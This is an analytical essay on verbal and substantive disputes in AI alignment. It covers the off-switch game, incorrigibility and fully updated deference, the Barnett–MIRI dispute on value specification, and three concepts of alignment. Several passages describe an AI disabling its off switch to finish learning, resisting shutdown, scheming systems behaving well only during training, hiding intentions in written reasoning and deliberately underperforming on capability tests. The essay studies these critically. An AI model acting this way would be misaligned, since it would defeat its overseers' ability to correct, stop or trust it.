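The essay *Normative assumptions*, also by Armstrong, defines normative assumptions as those that don't come from observation and that distinguish between pairs that produce the same behaviour. One example is the assumption that people's stated regrets are accurate. A Bayesian could express this as a prior that gives zero probability to any pair on which Nell regrets getting what she really wanted.

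Armstrong and Mindermann would hardly object. They say the probability of Nell's behaviour given her wants is undefined until somebody assigns probabilities to the planners. In their conclusion, they even describe normative assumptions as "shared priors, beyond simplicity". So if a Bayesian says "that's a prior" and Armstrong says "that's a normative assumption", they aren't contradicting each other, even if "prior" is used in its strict sense.

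The word "just" in "just a prior" can still mislead. It suggests that evidence will eventually correct the prior, but no observation of Nell's behaviour will correct the 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. It may also suggest that the numbers are a guess about an ordinary fact.

If both sides stop using "prior", "normative" and "assumption", they can still agree that several pairs fit the behaviour perfectly and that the robot needs a way to weight them. They may disagree about whether the weights could be based on simplicity, which is a substantive question about program length. They may also disagree about whether choosing the weights is a factual or a moral judgement.

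Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which the choice between explanations looks factual. Alice is playing poker against Bob, has a very strong hand, and calls his bet instead of folding. One explanation is that she wants to win his money and, judging by the cards, thinks she will probably win. The other is that she wants to seduce him by letting him win and, judging by how confidently he is playing, thinks she will probably lose. These explanations attribute opposite rewards to her, but anyone who could read the procedure in her head could see whether she was estimating her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner.

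Similarly, a brain scan might show whether Nell compares the drinks or reaches for tea by reflex. This evidence goes beyond her behaviour, so it could change the robot's probabilities. But somebody would still have to interpret the signals in her brain. A signal that rises whenever she sees tea could represent liking or dread, and to decide which, we might have to assume that people usually approach what they like.

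Other cases look more like moral judgements. *Normative assumptions* compares three shoppers who each pay more than usual. The first has just heard a random high number, the second has received a compliment from the seller, and the third has also received a compliment but knows that the exchange will be broadcast to the world. Armstrong calls the first biased and the third perfectly rational, and puts the second somewhere in between.

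Suppose two people agree about how a compliment changed what a shopper was willing to pay, how pleased she felt and whether she later regretted it. One says that a shopping assistant program should respect her choice, and the other says it should warn her about flattery. They can state this disagreement without the words "bias", "rational" or "preference", but perhaps not without "should", which may express a bedrock concept. If so, the programmer can't determine which weights to use by learning more facts about the shopper.

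A commenter on the essay suggested a more factual answer. We call it a bias when someone pays extra after hearing a random number, even though they might simply enjoy being influenced this way. The commenter thought we do so because people don't care about that sort of thing, and that we need psychology to find out what they do care about. This would settle some cases, but the two people arguing about flattery might accept all the psychology and still disagree.

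Armstrong and Mindermann describe their theorem as an instance of David Hume's point that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without extra assumptions. The comparison seems to skip a step. "Nell wants tea" sounds like a description of Nell, and someone could accept it without thinking that anybody ought to give her tea. The moral question arises when a designer decides that the robot should serve whatever the chosen pair counts as her wants. Some of the argument over whether the assumptions are "normative" may therefore be verbal, with one side discussing how to describe Nell and the other what a robot should do for her.

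Armstrong has diagnosed some of his own disputes in a similar way. He says that a conclusion about someone's preferences doesn't follow without a certain assumption, and his critics answer that it does follow, because the assumption is obviously true. He thinks the two sides accept the same things and differ mainly over whether people choose the assumption or discover it. This seems right about tea, but it is less clear about unfamiliar cases, such as people who have altered their own brains, where human judgements may stop agreeing. There, someone who thinks people choose the assumption might ask who gets to choose it, while someone who thinks there is a truth to discover would want to investigate the case.

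### Does uncertainty keep a system correctable?

Some researchers hope that an AI system will let people correct it if it is uncertain about what they want. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies this with a game between a robot and a human. The robot can act without waiting for the human, switch itself off, or propose the act and wait. If it waits, the human can allow the act or switch the robot off. The robot aims to do what is best for the human, but it doesn't know how much the act is worth to her.

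Suppose the act is worth either +3 or −2, with even odds, and being switched off is worth 0. Acting at once is worth 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × (−2) = 0.5 on average. If the human knows the value of the act and chooses well, she will allow it when it is worth +3 and stop it when it is worth −2. Waiting for her decision is then worth 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.5 on average. The robot does better by leaving the switch alone, and it needs no separate instruction to obey.

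Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot like this never loses by waiting for a rational human, and that it strictly gains if it thinks the act could be either good or bad. If it is certain of the act's value, it gains nothing by waiting, and it does worse by waiting if the human might make a mistake. For example, they say a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the toddler switch it off.

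So the robot also needs an assumption about human error. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, regardless of the act's value, the value of waiting in the example falls to 1.5 − 2.5e. The robot should wait only if e is below 40%. This threshold falls as the robot becomes more confident that the act is good.

| Robot's probability that the act is worth +3 | Value of acting at once | Waiting is better if the human errs less often than |
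|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 40% |
| 90% | 2.5 | 6.9% |
| 99% | 2.95 | 0.7% |

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), which studies a later version of the game, also finds that when the human isn't fully rational, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain. But a robot made as uncertain as possible would be bad at choosing which acts to propose.

### When the true values are missing from the prior

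The theorem assumes that the robot's beliefs about the human's values are sound. Suppose that, because of a programming mistake, the robot considers only +3 and +1 as possible values for the act, when the true value is −2. The human reaches for the switch. Both values the robot considers are positive, so it treats her move as a mistake. Its probability for −2 started at zero, and Bayes' rule can't raise a probability of zero, however often she objects.

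*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example of a faulty reward formula. A robot can take a safe route worth 1 or a risky route that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, and the human knows which. One robot in ten has a plus sign in its formula where there should be a minus, so it values the risky route at 2 or 54. Both values are higher than 1, so a faulty robot takes the risky route whatever the human orders. The result is a loss of 50 in 5% of cases, or 2.5 on average, which is more than the human can gain from the robots that work.

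An off switch on the risky route doesn't help if a faulty robot can ignore it. If the designers instead program the robot to shut down on command, regardless of its calculations, the human can order the safe route and switch the robot off if it disobeys. She then gets 1 from nine robots in ten and 0 from the other, or 0.9 on average. But this fix also fails if the robot can avoid the place where the switch works. Carey argues that people need an off switch mainly for cases where the designers have made some mistake, and the theorem assumes they haven't.

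The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) mentions a debate over whether the behaviour of robots that are uncertain about human values is a feature or a bug. Smitha Milli and three co-authors argued that a robot serving an irrational person shouldn't always obey. This is compatible with Carey's point, because disobedience can help the person if the robot's beliefs are sound but can be disastrous if they aren't. The two sides may still disagree about how often designers will get those beliefs right, and how much benefit they should give up in case they get them wrong.

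### Fully updated deference

Yudkowsky objects that a robot's uncertainty about what people want may not last. If the robot can learn what they want by watching them, it will eventually have nothing left to learn from them, and so no reason to defer. It may also foresee this and resist being switched off now, so that it can finish learning and act on the result. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) presents this objection, called "the problem of fully updated deference", as a reply by Yudkowsky's organisation, MIRI, to CHAI, Stuart Russell's research centre at Berkeley.

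Suppose the human in the example errs 10% of the time, so waiting for her decision is worth 1.25. The robot could instead disable the switch, study her until it knew whether the act was worth +3 or −2, and then decide for itself. If studying her doesn't reduce the payoff, this plan is worth 1.5.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already accepted that something like this could happen. In their game, the human's decision about the switch is the robot's only source of information, and they say that a robot with other sources might have a reason to disable the switch, learn more and then decide. So the two sides agree about what their assumptions imply, but differ over how far the result applies to real systems, which will have many other sources of information.

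Defenders of the uncertainty approach reply that if the robot has learned what people want, its resistance does not harm them. On this view, the problem comes from a prior that leaves out the truth, as in Carey's example. Critics can accept much of this, since they wanted a correctable system because they doubted that anyone could write a good enough prior. Designers also could not easily keep the robot uncertain by making it believe that human behaviour reveals nothing about human values, because it would then have no reason to treat someone reaching for the switch as evidence that its act was bad.

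### Three meanings of "uncertain"

Astral Codex Ten illustrates the objection with an AI system that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. The system doesn't know what that colour is, so it is uncertain about what people want, but this uncertainty wouldn't make it abandon the plan. "Uncertain about human values" can mean at least three things here.

| What the system is uncertain about | What it learns when someone reaches for the switch |
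|---|---|
| What people want, with the truth among the possibilities and people knowing more than it does | Its act is probably bad, so it has a reason to stop |
| A detail of a mistaken goal, such as the colour of the paperclips | Perhaps something about the colour, but nothing that counts against paperclips |
| Something that no observation could settle | Nothing, so it acts on its average estimate |

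In the last case, a robot that gave even odds to +3 and −2 would act because the average value is 0.5, even though it was as uncertain as the robot that waited.

People who say that uncertainty makes a system correctable usually have the first row in mind, while those who deny it are often thinking of the other two. If both adopted the table, they could agree about all three cases but still disagree about whether designers can build a system that belongs in the first row and stays there for as long as it matters. To treat the human's decision as evidence, the system must assume that people usually stop acts that are bad for them. Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies that the system can't learn this from behaviour alone, so designers would have to get at least some of the assumptions about human error right beforehand.

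Designers could also try to make a system correctable without relying on its uncertainty. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) argues that no system that maximises a single reward can meet all five standard requirements for correctability across a class of problems that includes chances to shut down or rewrite its own reward. The paper proposes several separate rewards in strict order, so that the system considers its task only after satisfying the safety rewards. A designer who chose this approach would accept that the system should sometimes stop even when, by its best estimate, people want it to continue.

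## Did the dispute over value specification turn on the phrase?

Critics of the uncertainty approach doubted that anyone could give a machine a good enough account of what people want. Researchers at MIRI had been saying for years that this would be hard. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, gave reasonable answers to most moral questions. Barnett (2023) argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that one of the difficulties MIRI had described was therefore smaller than it had seemed. Yudkowsky and his colleagues Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger replied that MIRI had never made the claim Barnett was arguing against. Barnett answered that he had never attributed that claim to MIRI.

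### The wish and the broom

The oldest text in the dispute is Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*. In the essay, your mother is inside a burning building, and you have a device that brings about whatever outcome you describe. You ask for her to be further from the centre of the building, and the device throws her out of it. You also wanted her to be alive and unhurt, but you didn't say so. Yudkowsky says a complete list of the judgements you would make about such outcomes is finite but not small.

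Soares used a gentler example in a 2017 talk. In the film *Fantasia*, Mickey Mouse orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron, and the broom floods the room. Suppose the broom scores 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it isn't. After a few trips, it might assign a 99.9% probability to the cauldron being full. Another bucket would raise that to 99.99%, and a wet floor doesn't lower its score, so it keeps pouring. Soares called the scene "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go, and said the first problem was that Mickey's instruction left out other things he cared about.

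MIRI's technical agenda of the same year, which Barnett quotes at length, says that nobody could plausibly write out an operator's full intentions in machine-readable form, even for simple tasks. It suggests that a system might instead learn them from examples, as programs learn to recognise cats. It adds that understanding the intentions isn't enough, since people know that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction and use contraceptives anyway. The agenda therefore already describes two difficulties, conveying what people want and making a system pursue it.

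### Barnett's argument and the first replies

Barnett accepts that MIRI never expected advanced systems to be ignorant of human values. He is concerned with what he calls the value identification or value specification problem. To solve it, people need a function that rates how good any outcome is, in a form they can inspect and connect to other programs. A system that merely understands what people value isn't enough, because it might lie about those values or say nothing.

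Barnett thought GPT-4 came close to providing a "human value function", because anyone can ask it whether an outcome is good and it answers about as well as an ordinary person. He expected later models, which would handle images as well as text, to be good enough to use as one. He concluded that one part of the problem had proved easier than MIRI expected, and that MIRI should become somewhat more optimistic. He didn't claim that GPT-4 cares about human values or that alignment is now easy.

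Yudkowsky replied in the comments that he thought it was hard to get any particular thing into a system's preferences, and harder still when that thing is as complicated as human values. He had never thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of. He compared good predictions to low-friction ball bearings in a perpetual motion machine. The machine would need them, but better bearings are no reason to expect it to work.

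Barnett objected that this answered a claim he had explicitly said he was not making. He had a point, and at least one reader admitted to skimming the paragraph that drew the distinction. But Barnett had added another clarifying paragraph after the first replies, and a year later he said he had been careless with his language.

### Banning the phrase

"Value specification" could name any of three tasks:

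1. Write down a function that ranks outcomes as people would.
2. Build a system that judges outcomes as people would and reports its judgements when asked.
3. Build a system that acts on those judgements.

The definition that Barnett took from Arbital, MIRI's reference site, is ambiguous between them. Bensinger pointed out that its phrase "pinpointing valuable outcomes to an advanced agent" might mean pinpointing them in the agent's beliefs or in its goals. GPT-4 is obviously relevant if it means beliefs, but if it means goals, the definition is about the third task, and a system that answers questions well may have made little progress on that.

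Barnett's own sense of the phrase falls between the first two tasks. Nobody wrote GPT-4's judgements down as a formula, but a program can send GPT-4 a description of an outcome and get back a rating, as it could with a hand-written function. Whether this counts as "specifying a function" is a question about words.

Other terms caused similar trouble. Barnett later described his subject as outer alignment (choosing the right objective for a system) as opposed to inner alignment (getting the system to pursue it). Yudkowsky objected that other people had invented this division years after his essay and that he didn't accept it. Lauro Langosco, another commenter, said Barnett was using "outer alignment" differently from most people, and that in his sense it was almost trivial to solve.

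Barnett responded by asking Langosco which of three things he meant: that Barnett's definition was different from MIRI's, that it was the same but the problem was still far from solved, or that the problem was nearly solved but not enough to overcome the hard parts of alignment. This is a good test for a verbal dispute, because only the first option is about the definition. Barnett thought the third option was the most plausible.

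With the phrase banned, the positions in the comments look roughly like this.

| Claim | Barnett | The MIRI respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can write out by hand a formula that ranks outcomes as people would | Yes | Yes |
| A superintelligence could predict people's judgements | Yes | Yes, and they say they always thought so |
| GPT-4's moral judgements are nearly as good as an ordinary person's | Yes | Soares doesn't dispute it |
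| MIRI's older texts treated getting such judgements as hard and important | Yes | No |
| Having them makes it noticeably easier to build a powerful system that acts well | Yes | No, or hardly |
| They would be a good enough target for a powerful system | Yes, up to about human level | Soares says no; Bensinger thinks the main obstacle is elsewhere |

The first three rows account for much of the anger, because each side kept defending claims that the other accepted. The last three are real disagreements, although the fourth is about what some texts meant.

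### What had the older texts claimed?

Barnett has some good evidence. Soares's paper *The Value Learning Problem* says that "safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be no easy task". This seems to describe something close to the second task, since the system already has a model of a human and the difficulty therefore can't be a failure to understand people. The Arbital page on value identification also lists the complexity of value as a central difficulty.

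Another Arbital page says that a function from a physical description of the universe to "our true intended notion of value" would probably solve the whole problem. Barnett takes this to show that MIRI considered such a function important. But the passage could be referring to a function far better than an ordinary person's judgement, which GPT-4 doesn't provide. Barnett answers that Yudkowsky has said elsewhere that he isn't asking for perfect alignment, only for a system that probably won't kill everyone. This supports Barnett's reading, but someone could want a modest result and still believe that only a very accurate function would achieve it.

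The respondents have good evidence too. Soares writes in his paper's abstract that a machine able to understand its designers' intentions "would not necessarily act as intended", and the remark about contraceptives makes the same point. A colleague who had worked on MIRI's write-ups of the cauldron example said it was meant to show how hard it is to describe, even in theory, an optimiser that fills a bucket without serious side effects, and was never a forecast of when a machine would manage to fill one. Another reader remembered it differently, saying that MIRI had repeatedly claimed that nobody knew how to direct a general-purpose AI to do simple everyday jobs without its wanting to take over the world.

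On balance, the texts don't show that MIRI only ever worried about the third task, or that it expected success at the second to remove most of the danger. Soares said in the comments that he saw choosing something worth optimising for as less than 20% of the problem. He also said he had often started with the fragility of human values because it was the easiest step for a new audience to follow. That would explain why readers thought it was the main difficulty.

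This part of the dispute is about words, but it isn't pointless, because the words record a forecast. People who are deciding how far to trust MIRI's current arguments may want to know how its earlier ones turned out. There are at least three forecasts to separate:

- **Timing.** Bensinger accepts that he and Yudkowsky didn't expect language ability like GPT-4's to arrive so early, before AI could match people in general science. This forecast failed.
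- **Effort.** If MIRI expected that getting usable moral judgements out of a machine would take a great deal of special work, this forecast did badly as well. The respondents deny having made it.
- **Conduct.** MIRI expected it to be very hard to make a superintelligence act on human values. GPT-4 isn't a superintelligence, so it couldn't have refuted this directly.

The timing forecast matters because, if machines understand language early, people have time to work with systems that understand them but can't yet overpower them. Barnett suggests that MIRI thought objectives would be hard to specify partly because it expected machines to understand language only just before they became extremely powerful, too late to use that understanding for alignment. As evidence, he cites a 2010 comment in which Yudkowsky praised a reader's remark that controlling Earth's destiny would be "only modestly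 harder than understanding a sentence in English". A commenter replied that the original remark was about how soon one ability would follow the other and had nothing to do with alignment. The commenter seems right about the remark, but Barnett's suggestion is also about timing, so the objection doesn't defeat it.

Barnett thinks MIRI's current arguments matter far more than its old ones. A reader could accept everything he says about the texts and still agree with Yudkowsky about the danger.

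### Does good judgement make good conduct easier?

The complexity of value was supposed to make the third task harder because a training process is very unlikely to hit such a small target by chance. According to one commenter's summary, which Barnett called reasonably accurate, his reply was that the target is no longer hard to describe, because a short piece of code can now contain the instruction "ask GPT what's good". A critic answered that a short piece of code can also dial a random phone number and ask whoever picks up, and that nobody thinks this helps with alignment. Others found the comparison unfair because a stranger on the phone is slow and knows nothing about the decision, whereas designers could build a language model into the system.

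Another commenter raised a more serious difficulty, which is that once a system has a good model of the world, every goal becomes easier to describe, including the bad ones. Suppose that human values take 10,010 bits to describe from scratch and some rival goal takes 10,000. With a good model of the world to refer to, they might take 30 bits and 20 bits. Under the coin-flip weighting from the dispute over counting arguments, the rival is 1,024 times as probable in both cases, so the model of the world doesn't make training any more likely to find human values.

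This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a shorter description is enough. It is less effective against Barnett's proposal, because he didn't intend to leave the goal to chance. When Daniel Kokotajlo asked whether the plan was to have a language model rate outcomes and train another system to earn high ratings, Barnett said it basically was, and gave the general strategy a better-than-even chance of working to his satisfaction. The plan also assumes a solution to inner alignment, so that the second system adopts the aim. Kokotajlo said this assumption sounded like "basically the whole alignment problem".

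A defender of MIRI's view argued that it is much harder to instil a preference than a belief because reality "bites back" against false beliefs. A system that is wrong about physics will make mistakes in many tasks, and training will correct it. But a scheming system that wants to calculate digits of pi will make diamonds for its designers just as well as a system that wants diamonds, so training has nothing to correct.

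A critic replied that designers decide what training penalizes. If half of the training examples reward decent conduct, a system that behaves badly will lose as much reward as one that gets its facts wrong. This is true of bad behaviour somebody can detect during training, but a scheming system behaves well while it is being trained.

Part of this argument is still verbal, because people were using "care" in different ways. One commenter asked how anybody could know that GPT-4 only predicts human preferences and doesn't have them. Vojta Kovarik, who mostly shares MIRI's view, was willing to say that current language models do care about our preferences. He thought the problem had always been making powerful systems care robustly, without competing aims, in unfamiliar situations and under much stronger pressure to succeed. Without the word "care", both sides can agree that GPT-4 usually does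 what its users intend, but they still disagree about whether a far more capable system, trained in a similar way, would do the same. Kovarik said he would change his mind if there were a model that nobody could trick into ignoring its guardrails, even without extra filters on its inputs and outputs.

GPT-4's good conduct may tell us little about such a system. The philosopher Nick Bostrom warned in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) that AI systems might get safer as they got smarter, until one became capable enough to turn against its makers. If so, we should expect a weak system to behave well whether or not its successors will be dangerous. Barnett has replied that this would be a fair answer if GPT-4 were only pretending to be helpful, which he doubts. But Bostrom also described a case without pretence, in which a system that wants to make its project's sponsor happy behaves well until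 it can put electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain.

GPT-4 can explain what would happen if somebody switched it off, and it doesn't resist. Barnett's evidence should therefore still reduce confidence that even a weak general system would resist, but it counts much less against the view that only systems capable of succeeding would do so.

Evidence since then partly supports each side. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* reports that the main inner-alignment problem seen in practice so far is the misaligned persona, in which a model takes on a badly behaved character. Such a model can presumably still tell right from wrong, so these cases support MIRI's distinction between judging well and acting well. But the same essay also lowers its estimate of the chance that training a model purely to predict text would turn it into an agent with its own aims, from 5–10%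 to 1–5%. This supports Barnett, because his plan relies on a model that answers questions about value without pursuing some other goal. Neither finding is strong evidence about systems more capable than the people checking them.

### Would the judgements survive strong optimisation?

Soares also raised an objection that would apply even if a system actually adopted a language model's judgements as its goal. He commented that the hard part of specifying values is singling out "concepts that are robustly worth optimizing for", and that answering moral dilemmas as well as a person does isn't enough to do this.

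Suppose a model rates outcomes very well, but for every million plans it rates, it gives top marks to one that is disastrous. If we test it on 1,000 plans, we have about a 0.1% chance of noticing the flaw. A powerful system that searches a billion plans for those with top marks will find about 1,000 disastrous ones. If only ten plans in the billion deserve top marks, a system that chooses at random among the top-rated plans will choose a disastrous one about 99% of the time. Belrose and Pope expected much the same of their imaginary hospital system.

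Barnett's main answer is that MIRI's own examples never required such a high standard, since knowing that a mother shouldn't be thrown out of a building doesn't take superhuman moral judgement. He also asked whether a very moral and intelligent person who gained godlike powers would destroy the world despite their best intentions. One commenter thought they probably would, unless they were exceptionally moral and intelligent, because being a good neighbour doesn't make someone a good "god-emperor". Soares is less pessimistic. He thinks sufficiently careful people could identify what is worth optimising for if they did it indirectly, for example by pointing a system at the conclusions they would reach after long reflection. He expects worse results from pointing it at a language model's version of those conclusions, because small errors in how the model represents human reflection would lead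 to large differences in the outcome.

Here too, some of the disagreement came from a phrase. A commenter noticed that Barnett and most readers used "human values" for what people say they value when asked, while MIRI used it for what people would value after an idealised process of reflection. GPT-4 can report the first fairly well, but the second might depend on ideas nobody has had yet. Separating these meanings still leaves the substantive question of which one a powerful system would need in order to be safe.

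Bensinger didn't think the main point in dispute was how good a system's moral judgement had to be. He would settle for a system that let people correct it, built the technology for copying human brains onto computers, and then shut itself down. Such a system wouldn't need to solve difficult moral problems. He thought it would still be very hard to build, partly because training a system to be competent works against making it correctable, and partly because nobody can safely give a system realistic practice at not destroying the world. So even if Barnett had shown that ordinary moral judgement is good enough, he would have answered Soares but not Bensinger.

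*How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* offers a reason for limited optimism. Image classifiers make mistakes that no person would make, yet they can be reliable enough for real use, and the essay suggests that the same might be true of systems with somewhat alien motives. The comparison is weaker for powerful optimisers, because an image classifier doesn't search for images that it would misclassify. The essay says that depending on smarter-than-human systems with strange drives to turn down opportunities for power would be extremely dangerous, though it rates this as more likely to work than Yudkowsky and Soares do.

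Barnett grants that strange errors could appear when a system optimises a human-level account of our values to the extreme. He hopes that by then people would have millions of trustworthy systems, each about as capable as a person, to help deal with them. These systems could help only if their designers had already succeeded at the third task for them.

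## When is the meaning of a word worth arguing over?

Part of Barnett's dispute with MIRI was about what some old texts meant, but it mattered to anyone deciding how far to trust MIRI's forecasts. Chalmers allows for cases like this. He says words can matter to historians and literary critics, who study the people who used them, and in laws, contracts and promises. In a Monty Python sketch, a customer pays five pounds for an argument and complains that he is only getting contradiction. He and the man he has paid may agree about everything they have said to each other and differ only over what counts as an argument, but the answer determines whether the man has earned the five pounds.

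A word can also matter when no rule or contract mentions it. If people start to call an interrogation method "torture", they will probably think much worse of it, even if they learn nothing new about what the interrogators do. A dispute over whether to call it that is verbal, but not merely verbal. Chalmers accepts that there may then be a serious practical question about what we ought to count as torture.

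### Negotiating over a word

Two organisers of a village show disagree about whether a cake made from a packet mix is "homemade". They know exactly how the baker made it, and they know people use the word both ways. One says the cake is homemade, because she wants beginners to enter the competition. The other says it isn't, because he wants the prize to go to a skilled baker. They are arguing about how the show ought to use the word "homemade", though neither of them talks about the word itself. Philosophers call this a metalinguistic negotiation.

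Kocurek's *Modeling Metadisputes*, which draws on work by the philosophers David Plunkett and Tim Sundell, describes two astronomers who disagree about Pluto. Ann says that Pluto is a planet because it has the right size and shape. Ben answers that Haumea, another distant body, has very similar properties, and that nobody should define "planet" so arbitrarily. They may know all the astronomy, and may even know that they use the word differently. James could end the campers' dispute by separating two senses of "going round", but separating two senses of "planet" would not end Ann and Ben's, because they are deciding how to classify Pluto.

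People in such disputes usually think they are talking about cakes or planets, so calling the dispute a negotiation over a word implies that they are wrong about their own conversation. Kocurek's discussion of disputes over what exists suggests a reply to this objection, which is that somebody must be mistaken on the rival interpretation too. If the two organisers mean the same thing by "homemade", at least one of them is wrong about whether the cake is homemade, despite knowing exactly how the baker made it. If they mean different things, they may both be right about the cake and wrong only in thinking that they contradict each other.

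So we can't reject either interpretation just because it implies a mistake. What people do next is better evidence. Suppose somebody told the organisers that people use "homemade" both ways, and this was news to them. If they stopped arguing, they had probably just misunderstood each other, but if they went on to argue about beginners and skill, they were probably negotiating, or had started to. Kocurek suspects that in some philosophical disputes there is no fact about which interpretation is right. As long as the organisers can decide who may enter, they don't need to settle that.

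### Three concepts of alignment

Some arguments about whether a system is "aligned" look like negotiations of this kind. In *Position*, Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) point out that alignment is a relation, so anyone who uses the word should be able to say what they want to align and with what. They distinguish three concepts that correspond to different answers.

| Concept | What should be aligned | With what | Example of a failure |
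|---|---|---|---|
| Task reliability | Behaviour that developers can measure on particular tasks | The developers' intentions | A chatbot invents a citation |
| Social judiciousness | Systems as people actually use them | A social or moral standard from outside the system | A video site's recommendations polarise its viewers |
| Takeover avoidance | What a very capable future system is trying to bring about | Aims that don't lead it to take control from people | A system hides its aims until nobody can stop it |

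Suppose the developers of a video site want as many clicks as possible, and their recommendation system gets those clicks by making people addicted. The system is aligned in the sense of task reliability, since it does what its developers want, but not in the sense of social judiciousness. Two people who agree about the clicks and the addiction could still argue about whether the system is "aligned", and that argument would be verbal.

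Jha and colleagues make the stronger claim that the three concepts set competing priorities. Their main example is hallucination, in which a language model states something false as if it were a fact. Suppose a developer reduces the number of answers with invented sources from ten in a hundred to two. This improves task reliability, and it also improves social judiciousness because the model will spread less misinformation. But a researcher who worries about takeover may object that a more accurate model is also more capable. If it were scheming, it might be better at understanding its situation, deceiving its overseers, or deliberately doing badly on a test of dangerous abilities. On this view, fewer hallucinations may be undesirable unless developers also add specific countermeasures.

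How serious this is probably depends on how the developer reduces the errors. Training the model to say "I don't know" about obscure books would help a schemer much less than training it to judge more accurately what it knows about itself, including whether somebody is testing it, could. A more accurate model might even be easier to supervise if it also reported on its own work more accurately. Jha and colleagues argue that the trade-off exists but don't measure it, and they leave to future research how often methods that reduce hallucination also increase the abilities needed for scheming.

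The example also doesn't quite fit their own definition, under which a system is misaligned in the takeover sense if it optimises for undesirable effects. Greater accuracy doesn't necessarily change what a system is trying to do, but it makes a system that already has bad aims more dangerous. The developer could therefore increase the risk of a takeover without making the system less aligned in that sense.

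Another of their examples has the same limitation. Developers can train a model so that the reasoning it writes before answering never looks objectionable. They get the text they wanted, but according to research that Jha and colleagues cite, the model may learn to hide its intentions. The training makes bad aims harder to detect, though it doesn't necessarily create them.

The video site is a better example of direct conflict, because its developers want clicks regardless of the consequences, and the social standard forbids that. As long as they want this, no system can satisfy both the developers and the standard.

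### Do the concepts really compete?

Jha and colleagues consider the objection that all these concerns belong to a single broad concept of alignment. They reply that if an intervention helps with one ideal and harms another, no single ideal can include both. They compare the ideals to "red all over" and "green all over", which can't both be true of the same thing.

The comparison seems too strong. A drug can lower a patient's blood pressure and damage her kidneys, but a person can have both healthy blood pressure and healthy kidneys, and the word "health" covers both. Similarly, a system could do its tasks well, cause no social harm and never try to take control. Still, somebody who calls the drug "good for her health" must have weighed the benefit against the damage. Somebody who says that fewer hallucinations make a model "more aligned" overall has also weighed several things against each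 other, and ought to say how.

Another objection is that researchers disagree only about values. Jha and colleagues answer that almost nobody wants an AI takeover, so researchers who give it low priority must think it implausible, and the disagreement is therefore about facts. Many of these researchers probably do think it implausible. But someone could think a takeover fairly likely and still work on biased medical software, either because they see no useful way to prevent one or because they think patients suffering now should come first.

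They take more seriously the suggestion that the ideals rarely conflict in practice. They accept that filtering a model's training data may help with both social harms and takeover, with little loss of the abilities its users need, and that outside evaluations of models could be useful from several points of view. But an auditor still has to choose what to test. A test of whether a model can copy itself to another computer is little evidence of whether it treats ethnic groups fairly. This is a good reason to state what an audit is for, but it is weak evidence that the ideals conflict, since an auditor with enough time could run both tests. Nobody seems to have counted how often the ideals conflict, so it is hard to say whether such cases are typical.

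### A dispute about alignment or about funding?

Suppose a foundation can afford only one of two projects. One would reduce a chatbot's false medical claims, and the other would look for ways to detect models that behave well only during tests. Two trustees each call their favourite "the real alignment problem". They would still disagree about which project to fund if they stopped using the word "alignment". They may disagree about how likely an AI takeover is, whether the detection project would work, or how to weigh today's patients against people in the future.

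Suppose one trustee agrees to call her own project "reliability research" instead of "alignment". She still has no reason to change her vote, so her dispute with the other trustee is a substantive one about what to fund. They would have had the same dispute if the field had used three different words from the start. Jha and colleagues are right that a general appeal to "alignment" can hide such disagreements, but competing priorities don't show that people disagree about what alignment is.

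The word would matter if the foundation's rules required its money to go to "alignment research". The trustees would then have to decide what the rules meant, or rewrite them. Jha and colleagues give a real example from the European Union's AI Act, which mentions alignment with human intent but doesn't distinguish the three concepts when it discusses audits. An auditor could therefore carefully test the wrong thing. Jha and colleagues also recommend that conferences choose separate reviewers for different kinds of alignment research, partly because researchers on ethics and on safety mostly cite their own communities.

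### Who benefits from an ambiguous word?

Some people may prefer to leave a word ambiguous. Suppose a company says its model is aligned, meaning that the model scored well in training based on people's ratings of its answers. A politician takes this to mean that the model shares society's values. Their agreement that "the model is aligned" is only verbal, and it helps the company. If a critic objects that the model has no values, the company can say it meant only the ratings.

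LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026), in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, argue that this pattern is common. A word is polysemous if it has several related meanings. They call polysemy strategic when people can use a word to suggest one meaning while still being able to fall back on another. They call this "glosslighting" when the word has a narrow technical definition but still suggests its everyday meaning. For example, "hallucination" suggests a mind that perceives things, though its technical definition may cover only false output.

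LaCroix and colleagues' evidence about particular words consists of examples they chose, some of them striking. An influential paper on "chain-of-thought" prompting, in which a model writes intermediate steps before its answer, leaves open whether the network is really reasoning, but its title says that the method elicits reasoning. LaCroix and colleagues also point out that John McCarthy introduced the term "artificial intelligence" in 1955 partly to attract funding for a summer workshop.

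These examples show that both kinds of meaning are in use, and that researchers are sometimes more careful in the text of a paper than in its title. They are much weaker evidence that readers form false beliefs, or that anyone makes money from the ambiguity. McCarthy's choice of name is evidence of a motive, but a duller name might have raised just as much money. A researcher could test the claim by giving investors two descriptions of the same product, one calling it "aligned" and the other saying its makers trained it on people's ratings. If investors judged the product equally safe and offered the same amount under both descriptions, the ambiguity probably wouldn't be helping the company much.

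For LaCroix and colleagues, it is enough that the effects are foreseeable and that institutions encourage them, even if speakers don't intend to deceive anyone. This is reasonable, because a company can profit from a misunderstanding that none of its staff planned. But "strategic" normally implies a plan, and "glosslighting" sounds like "gaslighting", which is usually deliberate. The paper's own terms might therefore be strategically polysemous by its definition, since a reader could easily conclude that AI researchers are lying, and a defender of the paper could then point to the definition to deny that it says so.

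### Does "reward" mislead researchers?

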